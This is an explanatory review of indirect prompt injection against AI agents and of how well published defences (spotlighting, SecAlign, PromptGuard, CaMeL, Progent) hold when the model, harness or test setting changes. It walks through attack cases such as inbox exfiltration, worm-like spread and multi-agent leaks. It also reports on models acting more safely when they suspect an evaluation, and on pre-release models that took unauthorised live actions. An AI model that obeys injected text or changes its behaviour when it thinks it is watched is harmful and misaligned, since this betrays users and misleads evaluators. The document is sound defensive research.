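# Whether defences against indirect prompt injection hold across models, agents and deployments

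## What indirect prompt injection is, and what it means for a defence to carry over

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read later (an email, a web page, a shared file, the output of a tool), and the model acts on them as though its user had asked. The user is the victim and may never notice the attack, whereas in the older, direct form of prompt injection the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to ignore its developer's instructions.

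The attack matters most for agents, meaning language models that read outside content and act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Researchers and companies have developed many defences, and they report attack success rates close to zero for many of them. They measured each rate on models, agent programs and test tasks that they chose themselves. It is hard to know whether a rate would stay as low if any of these changed, because different defences depend on different features of the setup.

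### How a message can steer the model that reads it

An agent works in a loop, which *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets out in pseudocode. The model reads the user's request and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "read the last twenty emails". The harness, the program around the model, carries out the call and returns the result or any error for the model to read next. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

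Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise their last twenty messages and post the summary to their own Slack account. (This example follows one from Shi and colleagues.) The assistant calls its mail tool to read the messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains a request to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model treats this request as part of its task, its next tool call sends the inbox to the stranger. It then posts the summary as requested, and the user sees a completed task.

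None of this requires an ordinary software bug. The mail tool returned the right messages, and the model followed an instruction, as it had been trained to do. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that a language model takes in a single stream of tokens (the word fragments into which software cuts text) with no built-in boundary between its parts. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all end up in that stream. Chat formats put markers between them, but the markers are tokens too. The model is trained to treat them as boundaries, but no mechanism enforces the separation.

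Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices. Some callers learned to produce the control tones themselves and made free long-distance calls. The phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. A separate channel would also be desirable in language models, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to build one into current architectures.

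They also point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to some account is harmless when the user types it but an attack when the same words appear in an email. Whether a text is an injection depends on who wrote it and whether the user would want the assistant to follow it, and neither can be determined from the text alone. An injection can even be accidental, when a model too readily acts on instructions that an honest author meant for a human reader.

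*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker prompted the model directly. Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, gave them tools for search, email, an address book and a small memory, and fed them content containing planted instructions. In one demonstration, an email assistant read a hostile message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, so that it could spread between assistants like a computer worm. They also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, a real product, with text hidden from the user on a web page.

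These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. In one of them, an injection against a code-completion tool worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs, which hinted that an injection's success depends heavily on its context.

### Four families of defence

A defence can act on the wording of the prompt, on the model's weights, on outside text before the model reads it, or on the model's actions before they take effect. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into six classes instead. Two of these, redesigned agents and rule-based checks, belong to the last of the four groups above, policy enforcement, because code outside the model makes the final decision. Some systems, such as those that use a second model to audit each tool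 call, don't fit neatly into one group.

**Prompt-level defences** add instructions or markings to show the model which text to distrust. Spotlighting, Hines and colleagues' method, comes in three strengths. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, for instance in place of every space, and the system prompt tells the model to work on text containing that character but never follow instructions in it. Encoding converts the text into a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode. In the email assistant, every message, including the stranger's, would reach the model in this altered form.

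Hines and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on a summarising task, datamarking cut the attack success rate (ASR, here the share of documents whose instruction the model followed) from about 50% to 3.1%.

The method works only if the model can still do its tasks on altered text. GPT-4 could handle encoded documents, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got much worse at its tasks, and Hines and colleagues advise against encoding for weaker models. The attacker must also be unable to imitate the marking. An attacker who learns the delimiters can write them into the email, so Hines and colleagues do not recommend delimiting, and they suggest changing the datamarking character at random.

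Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why the defence works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters of an email, and attributes the effect mainly to the markers breaking the attack's trigger words into unfamiliar tokens. If that is right, the protection depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens and on the language of the email, and the Gemini paper predicts that it will fail in some languages.

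**Trained defences** change the model itself. SecAlign, by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, starts from a public collection of exercises, each with an instruction, some data and a good answer. The method splices the instruction from one exercise into the data of another. This gives an input x with an injection in it, a desirable response y_w that answers the original instruction, and an undesirable response y_l that answers the injected one. No human has to label anything. Training then minimises

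L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function, and β (0.1 in the paper) scales the difference. The loss falls as the model favours y_w over y_l more strongly than the frozen copy did. Earlier trained defences rewarded only the desirable response. Chen and colleagues argue that this barely changes the probability of the undesirable one, because so many other responses are possible.

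SecAlign assumes that the trusted instruction sits in one slot of the input and the untrusted data in another. Chen and colleagues warn that the model needs the exact prompt format it was trained on, and that performance may drop unpredictably without it. An agent program that puts tool results outside the data slot breaks this condition. Ji and colleagues suspect that a later SecAlign model did poorly in agent tests because of a related mismatch, having been trained on documents but attacked through tool results. The defender also needs access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model do not have. Finally, SecAlign trains the model never to follow instructions inside data, which suits an assistant that summarises email but works less well when a user says "do the things on the to-do list Alice sent me".

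**Detectors** screen text before it reaches the agent's model and don't change the model itself. One example is PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* documents the larger version, which has 86 million parameters. It labels text as benign or malicious, up to 512 tokens at a time, so a long email has to be split and checked in pieces. The harness can then drop a message labelled malicious or stop the run.

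PromptGuard flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would do harm or succeed. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the objective was too broad to be useful. As in the fifty-dollar example, a classifier that sees only the email cannot know what the user wanted, so the detector relies on attacks looking like known attacks. It may also raise false alarms on a mailbox full of IT notices and terse orders from managers that it would not raise on ordinary web text. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* therefore recommends further training on data from the application at hand. Meta does not present such screening as sufficient alone, and *LlamaFirewall* (2025), its wider guardrail system for agents, calls for a monitor as a final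 layer of defence.

**Policy enforcement** accepts that the model may fall for the message and limits what can follow. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes furthest. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing from outside. It writes a short Python program: fetch twenty messages, summarise them, post the summary to the user's Slack. A second, quarantined model does the summarising. This model reads the hostile message but has no tools, and its output goes into a variable whose contents the planner never sees. The program has no line that forwards the inbox, and the stranger cannot add one. (The isolation has to be complete, of course. Ji and colleagues found a case in which an error message carried outside text back to the planner.)

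The attacker can still try to corrupt the data, for example by putting a false address in a message from which the program extracts a recipient. To guard against this, CaMeL tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, describes the tags as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the arguments and their tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

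CaMeL's guarantee depends on a planner that can write the whole program before the agent reads any email. Alice's to-do list is also difficult for this design, because the steps are in the email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to pull sales figures from a billing service whose old address no longer works. An agent with a fixed plan repeats the failed call instead of looking up the new address, as a useful agent would.

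Policies can also be fitted too closely to one set of tasks. Xiang and colleagues discuss a payment rule, used by CaMeL in a benchmark, that requires the recipient's details to come from the user. If a user asked the assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule would block the payment because the payee's details come from the invoice. It would also allow a payment to the right person even if a hostile web page had inflated the amount.

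The guarantee also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one of which coordinated the other two. The coordinator correctly treated a database entry as untrusted, but then included a summary of it in its request to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, based its plan on it, and emailed private data to the attacker, even though each agent on its own had followed the rules.

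Progent, the system of Shi and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop but checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is the user", and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect at once if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows no new calls. Otherwise the change needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, compares the two sets, so text in an email cannot disguise an expansion as a restriction.

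Xiang and colleagues object that Progent feeds unrestricted outside text to the model that updates the policy, so an attacker can target that model. The solver does catch the resulting expansion of the policy, but this helps only if a person or a rule then refuses it. A user who clicks "yes" to everything loses the protection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent also assumes an honest user and does not stop attacks that stay within the allowed actions or that target only the text of the answer. For example, if the stranger's email made the assistant post a false summary to the right Slack account, Progent would allow every tool call.

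### What can change between the test and the use

A team that adopts a published defence for its own email assistant will rarely copy the original test conditions. At least six things can differ:

- The model. A different one cuts text into different tokens, copes better or worse with encoded text, and may be more or less inclined to obey a stray instruction in the first place.
- The harness. The same model gets other prompts and tools in another program, and tool results may land in another part of its input. The program may also hand work from one agent to another.
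- The tasks. Summarising email never requires the assistant to follow an email. Paying bills and working through to-do lists do.
- The kind of attack. A demand to ignore all previous instructions is one thing, and a plausible line in an invoice with a false account number is another.
- The attacker's effort. Ji and colleagues model an attacker who knows nothing about the system and reuses fixed templates (a static attack). Chen and colleagues let theirs use the full weights of the model to optimise the injected text against the defence (an adaptive attack).
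- The deployment. Real mailboxes hold long threads in several languages, vendors add safeguards of their own, and tired people answer the approval requests.

These changes often happen together. A product release can bring a new model, system prompt and tool at once, and if the attack success rate then changes, nobody can tell which of the three caused it.

Defence transfer means that a defence still lowers the attack success rate, without an unacceptable loss of useful work, in a setting other than the one in which its makers built or tested it. It is easily confused with attack transfer, which means that an attack that worked on one model or harness also works on another. Attack transfer lets an attacker who cannot inspect a company's email assistant rehearse on a freely available model.

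A defence can appear to work on a new model only because the attack failed to transfer. Suppose a tester tunes a set of hostile emails on one model, then tries them on a second model with the defence on, and none succeed. The defence may have stopped them, or they may have failed on the second model even without it. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their optimised attacks by running them against each model after its defensive training, so that the attack fitted its target. A tester who changes the model has to refit the attack, and also has to run it without the defence.

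### The relative reduction, and what it leaves out

A simple way to compare settings is the relative reduction in attack success:

R = 1 − ASR(defended) / ASR(undefended)

R is 1 if the defence stops every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if it makes more attacks succeed. In an invented example, a defence lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 8% in one setting, so R = 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. In another setting it lowers the rate from 10% to 8%, so R = 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The defence cut the rate by 80% in the first setting but only 20% in the second, so comparing only the defended rates would wrongly suggest that it carried over perfectly.

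Real baselines differ by far more than this. Ji and colleagues ran GPT-4o without any defence on three collections of simulated agent tasks. The average attack success rate, as a share of attacked test cases, was 15.62% on AgentDojo, 31.04% on Agent Security Bench and 2.66% on InjecAgent. Within AgentDojo, four ways of phrasing the injection gave rates from 3.66% to 47.69%. Shi and colleagues, also testing GPT-4o on AgentDojo, measured a baseline of 39.9%. So even the same model and benchmark can give different baselines, and a tester cannot rely on a figure from another paper. Hines and colleagues also found attack success hard to interpret in absolute terms in their own data, and preferred to look at relative differences.

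R is undefined when the undefended rate is zero, and it means little when that rate is tiny. Ji and colleagues recorded a rate of 0.19% in the plainer of InjecAgent's two variants, or two successful attacks in 1,054 cases. A defence that happened to stop both would score R = 1. R also doesn't show the remaining risk, since a fall from 90% to 18% gives the same 0.8 as a fall from 40% to 8%. Both raw rates should therefore be reported alongside R.

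R also does not measure how much a defence limits the agent's usefulness. An email assistant that refuses to open email is immune to hostile email, but it cannot do its job. Benign utility measures this loss: it is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to test IsolateGPT, a design in which one model plans and separate models carry out the steps. It cut the average attack success rate from 15.62% to 0.52%, an R of about 0.97, but it also cut benign utility from 80.41% to 37.11%, which few users would accept.

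Utility also matters when interpreting the undefended baseline. With no defence, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 6.04% on AgentDojo, well below GPT-4o's, but it completed only 28.87% of the ordinary tasks. An agent that struggles to send the user's email will probably also struggle to send the attacker's. The low attack success rate did not carry over to Agent Security Bench, where 60.56% of attacks on the same model succeeded, about twice GPT-4o's rate.

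Meta accounts for the loss of utility by fixing it in advance. It reports in its model card that PromptGuard prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo at a 3% reduction in utility. Fixing the loss allows a fair comparison between detectors on one benchmark. In a real mailbox, the same alarm threshold may reduce utility by more or less than 3%, and the only way to find out is to measure utility there with the detector on and off.

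## Choosing a test environment: simulated tools, sandboxes and real systems

The most convincing way for a team to test whether a published defence would protect its email assistant is to run it in the finished product, with real mail and real tools. But a successful attack there can leak real data, and a mailbox changes every day, so nobody can repeat the run exactly. Most researchers therefore test in simpler environments. Because these leave out parts of the real system, an attack can fail in the test but work in the real system, or the reverse.

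### From pasted text to live products

The simplest test involves no agent. The tester pastes a document containing an injection into the prompt, asks the model to work on the document, and checks whether the answer follows the injection. BIPIA, an early benchmark by Yi and colleagues, and the keyword test that Hines and colleagues ran on spotlighting both take this form. Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat on a new model. They show whether a model obeys text that it should only read, but because the model has no tools to call, they can't show whether it would take a harmful action, such as sending the user's inbox to a stranger.

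*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) added a single simulated tool call. Each case starts after the agent has called a tool, for example to get reviews of a dentist. The tool returns fixed text, and one of the reviews contains the attacker's instruction. The attack counts as a success if the agent next calls the tool that the attacker wants. Attacks that steal data need a second step, so GPT-4 invents the stolen data and the tester checks whether the agent emails it out. Zhan and colleagues paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, which they ran on 30 agents.

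The agent in these cases never makes a plan or finishes the user's task, so the test can't measure how much a defence reduces utility. The test is also a poor fit for CaMeL, which has to plan before the agent reads anything. The baseline had some protection too, because the prompt for most of the agents already included an instruction to avoid tool calls that could harm the user.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each simulation is a set of Python objects, such as an inbox and a calendar, and the tools are functions that read and change them. The agent chooses its own tools and may need up to 18 calls for one request. The injection is in an email or file that the agent must read to complete the request. After the run, ordinary code inspects the objects to check whether the appointment exists or the money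 has moved. Pairing the 97 user tasks with attacker goals gives 629 security cases, and running the tasks without an attack measures benign utility.

This makes comparisons between defences fairly consistent, because every team starts from the same inbox and applies the same checks. But the mock applications omit parts of real systems, such as logins, delivery failures and permissions. *AgentDyn*, a later benchmark, also criticises the tasks as too simple and static. Simulated cases can also be hard to transfer to other environments. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which runs entirely in simulation, notes that each of its attacks fits the tools and records of one environment and would need to be redesigned for a real deployment.

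Programming mock applications takes time. ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, instead uses a language model to simulate the tools by reading the agent's call and making up a plausible reply. Zhan and colleagues drew on ToolEmu's list of 330 tools, whereas AgentDojo has about 70. Debenedetti and colleagues object that an injection might fool the model simulating the tools as well as the agent, and might also fool a model that scores the run. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that such an emulation cannot reproduce every side effect of a real tool.

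Models are also unrealistic when they play people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark with 451 real people. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more complete information at the start, which inflated the agent's success rate. The study did not include attacks, but a defence such as Progent sometimes asks the user to approve an action, and a simulated user who approves too readily or reads too carefully would distort the result.

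A container gives the agent a real shell and file system inside an isolated environment that the tester can delete afterwards. Commands really run, and any errors are real. OpenAgentSafety uses this approach, as Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) note in *LivePI*. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines a virtual desktop with isolated web platforms, so testers can follow an attack from a web page to the operating system. A configuration file sets the starting state and where the injection appears, which makes the run repeatable. The agent still has no real accounts and interacts with no real people.

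Self-hosted websites are complete web applications that run on the tester's own server. The agent clicks through them as it would on the open web, but no outsider can change a page or be harmed. They don't change constantly as real sites do, and they lack the safeguards that real sites' operators use.

A tester can also record a real session, put an injection into the last tool result and let the model continue from there. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method for the coding scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public attack competition. Replaying a transcript avoids rerunning the earlier steps and starts every model from the same point. But the model being tested may not have produced those earlier steps, and might never have opened the hostile file on its own.

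The most realistic tests use live products. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, an agent program, on a rented server with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Across five models, between 10.7% and 29.6% of their 169 attack cases succeeded. With real accounts, they could check whether an email was actually sent. Testing this way limits coverage, and one of their attack routes, links to hostile code repositories, had only four cases.

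Live tests can also do damage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes an incident report from Anthropic about pre-release models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and the third-party test environment had an internet connection, in some cases by mistake.

### Agents that start an attack and don't finish it

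In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used self-hosted copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and of a Reddit-like forum, both filled with pages from the original sites. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write a post, issue or comment but cannot change the page layout or see inside the agent. The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address, and checked that each was achievable on the site. They combined each goal with two user requests for that site and two ways of writing the injection, giving 84 cases.

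Each case received two scores. For the first, a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted it from the user's request. For the second, a fixed rule checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted. The table gives some of the results as shares of the 84 cases. "Instruction hierarchy" is a defence that trains a model to give text from tools lower priority than instructions from the developer and the user.

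| Model and harness | Defence | Agent diverted | Attack completed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text-based browser | none | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, text-based browser | warning in system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, text-based browser | none | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling loop | instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
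| o1, tool-calling loop | instruction hierarchy | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | none | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

Across all setups, the injections diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of cases, but no more than 17% of attacks reached their goal. Evtimov and colleagues examined GPT-4o's actions by hand to see why. In nearly half of the cases, its first action served the attacker, but after that it often clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's request. They call this "security through incompetence". The agents they tested completed between 2% and 21% of ordinary web tasks when there was no attack.

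A tester who looked only at completed attacks would draw some odd conclusions from the table. The warning in GPT-4o's system prompt would score R = 1, because it stopped the one attack in 84 that had succeeded. Measured on diverted agents, R is about 0.48. GPT-4o-mini with the instruction hierarchy would look perfectly safe as well. In fact the injections diverted it in more than half of the cases, and it completed less than a third of the user's tasks. (Its harness differed from the undefended one, so the instruction hierarchy may not be to blame for all of this.)

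An attack can therefore fail because the agent is too weak to carry it out, even if the defence does nothing. That protection disappears when the product gets a better model. The agents in WASP date from 2025, and current ones can carry out much longer tasks, so the gap between how often attacks divert an agent and how often the agent completes them has probably narrowed.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found in AgentDojo that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest the same reason. This can't be the whole explanation. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIPIA also found more capable models more susceptible, and BIPIA's tests have no tools and no long task to fail at.

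*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a way to use AgentDojo to distinguish an agent that resists injections from one that is too weak to carry them out. The tester gives the agent the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests and compares its completion rate with the rate when the same tasks are injected. Suppose the agent completes 20% of the tasks as user requests and 10% as injections. The attacks then succeeded about half as often as the agent's ability allowed, so the 10% is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. If the agent completes 90% as user requests and 10% as injections, it is resisting most of the attacks it could carry out.

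Attacks can also fail because of a flaw in the test. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write attacker instructions for InjecAgent, about 30% lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale. An agent would have stopped to ask for it, and the test would have recorded a failed attack. The researchers corrected these instructions by hand. They also left out runs in which the harness could not interpret the model's output, because a garbled answer does not show that the model resisted the attack.

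### A hint that realistic scenarios are harder to attack

In the Arena, the most authentic scenarios had about half the attack success rate of the most artificial. Participants succeeded in 2.51% of attempts on coding agents, whose scenarios Dziemian and colleagues built from real open-source projects and authentic transcripts of coding tools. They succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-use agents, whose tools returned either fixed text or replies generated by a language model. The rate for computer-use agents, which work through screenshots and mouse clicks, was 3.13%.

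Dziemian and colleagues offer two related explanations for the low rate. The coding transcripts may resemble data that the models saw during safety training, and using real transcripts instead of simulated parts may also have lowered the rate. If either explanation is right, artificial tests exaggerate the danger, at least for undefended models.

But the 18 tool-use scenarios and 15 coding scenarios also differed in their tasks and attacker goals. Getting an email assistant to mark a message as read is a smaller request than getting a coding agent to insert a backdoor, and models may have had more training against the second. The injections were in message and review fields in the tool-use scenarios, and in code comments and configuration files in the coding scenarios.

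Dziemian and colleagues also ranked attack strategies by success in each setting, and only one strategy reached the top three in more than one setting. The study didn't control how much effort went into each scenario or model, since participants chose their own, and the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts, so a scenario that attracts many beginners, or many failed experiments by one persistent expert, gets a lower rate without being any safer.

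The computer-use results fit the realism explanation poorly. Those scenarios ran on lightweight web pages that Dziemian and colleagues built for the competition, yet their attack success rate was much closer to the rate for coding than to the rate for tool use. The ranking of the three settings also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool use. The computer-use figures exclude three models that could not process images.

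The confidence intervals are narrow (2.41% to 2.62% for coding) because there were many attempts, but they don't measure how much the rate would change with a different set of 15 scenarios. To isolate the effect of realism, a tester would have to use the same tasks and attacks and vary only whether the surrounding transcript was authentic or invented.

### The same attacks in simulation and in a live system

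Isbarov and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They studied agents that review code on GitHub, a site where strangers can propose changes to a project. A proposed change triggers an automated job, and the agent runs inside that job with access to the project's credentials. For each test, they created a temporary project, submitted a hostile change, let the real job run, checked the result and deleted everything. They ran each of their main scenarios five times on GitHub and got the same outcome for that scenario every time, so live tests can give consistent results.

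They then compared the live outcomes of 69 attack routes with the results in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. In the live system, 14 of the 69 worked. AgentDojo predicted that 12 would work, but only 4 of those did, so it missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14.

Only 4 attacks succeeded both live and in AgentDojo, even though the overall success rates were similar, at 20% live (14 of 69) and 17% in AgentDojo (12 of 69). InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live system on 79.7% of the attacks, more than AgentDojo's 73.9%, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did.

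Both kinds of error occur because the simulators don't reproduce everything on the real machine. During a real job, GitHub's software writes an access credential into a settings file, and an injection can ask the agent to read that file. The simulated shell has no such file and returns nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack, but on the real machine the agent gets the credential. The real machine also hides some variables from the agent and blocks some network traffic. The simulators do neither, so some attacks succeed in them that could not succeed on the real machine.

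These error rates do not carry over to email assistants or banking agents. Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included attacks that depend on the details of the live machine, and they point out that the designers of the three simulators never meant them to model it. They also think a simulator with these details added would do better. The result still matters for testing defences, because an attack that fails in the simulator for lack of a file will fail with or without the defence, so the test cannot be used to judge the defence.

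Replacing the model with a stand-in is riskier still. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) compares a rule-based imitation of a language model with GPT-4o-mini on injections hidden in computer security logs. Across 48 conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task. For blunt orders to ignore instructions, the predicted success rate was 92% and the actual rate was 0%. The imitation's designers had calibrated it on research from a time when such orders worked well.

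Isbarov and colleagues' comparison covered attacks but not defences. No published study seems to run the same attacks, with and without the same defence, in both a simulated and a live version of one system. *RedTeamCUA* runs its tests within its own sandbox. On OpenClaw, Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that filters inputs and checks tool calls. It caught every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but they had tailored it to their own cases and ran it only in the live setup, with one model. The Arena competition, which the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation advised on, did not include such a comparison either.

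The missing study would need runs in simulated and live environments, with the defence on and off in each. The tester could then compare R between the two.

Research on a different safety problem suggests that the effect of the test environment could vary by model. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models the same hazardous household and laboratory tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The instructions were innocent and there was no attacker. The share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the robot arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, one of which went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, so a chat test would have ranked some of the six models quite wrongly.

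### Why realism can push the rate either way

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a framework from robotics to sort out such differences. They define the gap for an agent π as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s is some measure of the agent in simulation and ψ_r is the same measure in reality. If the measure is the attack success rate, a positive G means that the simulation overstates the danger. If it is R, a positive G means that the simulation flatters the defence. Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the world responds (transitions), and what counts as success (rewards). They don't discuss prompt injection, but all four can affect it.

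Test emails tend to be short, tidy and in English. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5's error rate in tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the user's request was in Chinese instead of English. An agent may make similar errors in the tool calls an attacker wants, which would lower the attack success rate. A change of language could also raise that rate by weakening a defence. The Gemini researchers expected their marker-based defence to fail in some languages.

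Results also depend on how the harness presents a message to the model. In Zhao and colleagues' live setup, every group-chat attack succeeded against all five models. They discuss the possibility that a program passes group messages to the model in a role meant for instructions. A mock chat tool that returned the same messages as data would miss this. On web pages, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that small changes to the interface or context had a large effect.

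A real agent often has more tools than a test agent. A shell, for example, gives an attacker many more ways to steal a file than a mock email tool does. But an attack can also fail in a real system because the agent picks the wrong tool from a crowded list of similar ones, or because narrow permissions block an action that the simulation would have allowed.

Real services time out, return incomplete data or ask for a password. An attack that needs ten steps can fail at any of them, so a simulation in which every call works will overstate the success of long attacks. But real systems also contain things worth stealing that nobody thought to simulate, such as the credential on GitHub's machines.

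**Rewards.** Under rewards, Liu and colleagues include factors such as delay and fees, which many benchmarks ignore. The nearest equivalent in a security test is the rule for what counts as a successful attack. InjecAgent counts a direct-harm attack as successful if the agent calls the harmful tool, while WASP requires the site to end up in the attacker's chosen state. Most Arena scenarios require both the harmful action and a final answer that hides it from the user, so an attacker who doesn't need to hide the action would succeed more often than the Arena's rates suggest. But the Arena's attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and few real attackers know that much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

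### Whether models notice that they are in a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use. In Alt's experiments, the visible reasoning suggested such a suspicion in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of episodes where the model acted step by step. All three open-weight models were unsafe less often in episodes with a suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was unsafe in 24% of episodes with a suspicion and 39% of those without. This does not prove that the suspicion caused the caution, and suspicious models were not always cautious. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to go ahead, and poured bleach into acid.

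This is hard to measure because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. *Propensity Inference* (2026) looked for unprompted remarks about being tested, but could check only models whose reasoning was consistently available. The GPT models in Alt's study showed too little of their reasoning to allow a conclusion.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small open models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and sorted the reasons the models gave. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial details such as made-up names. Near 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and roughly 35% of the reasons referred to a known benchmark or the prompt's apparent purpose. Mock inboxes full of invented people contain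 many such artificial details. But the models were asked directly whether the prompt was a test, and might not have made this judgement otherwise.

None of this evidence concerns prompt injection. The Arena results are weak evidence to the contrary. If suspicion of a test had been the main influence, the artificial tool-use scenarios should have been harder to attack than the authentic coding ones, but they were easier.

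The effect on R of a model suspecting a test depends on when the suspicion arises. If suspicion lowers the attack success rate in the same proportion with and without the defence, R stays the same and only the raw rates are misleading. But a prompt-level defence that warns about hostile instructions might itself lead the model to suspect a test, and some of the improvement would then disappear once the warning appeared in every ordinary session.

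## Testing the defence on other language models

If the test environment stays the same and only the agent's language model changes, as when a company upgrades its email assistant, the tester's checks depend on the type of defence. A trained defence is part of the old model's weights, so the team has to repeat the training on the new model and check whether it still works. A wrapper, such as a prompt-level defence or a detector, can stay in place, but the new model may respond to it differently. In both cases, the team also has to consider where its test attacks came from, because attacks found on a weaker model may fail on the new one even if the defence does nothing.

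### Training the defence into a new model

SecAlign trains a model on documents that contain an injection, and teaches it to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the injected one. Chen and colleagues originally reported almost no loss of utility. In *Meta-SecAlign*, however, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, tested it as an agent, and found that the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

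Part of the cause was the position of the training injections. They always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is at first the user's own request, and the model answered it with an empty message. Chen and colleagues therefore moved about half of the injections to the beginning. They also had the undefended model write the training answers, in place of answers from an outdated model. Either change alone gave a utility of only 15.5%, but the two together gave 84.5%. (This is higher than the undefended model's score because that model often looped or produced no usable tool call. Chen and colleagues don't know why the training cured this.)

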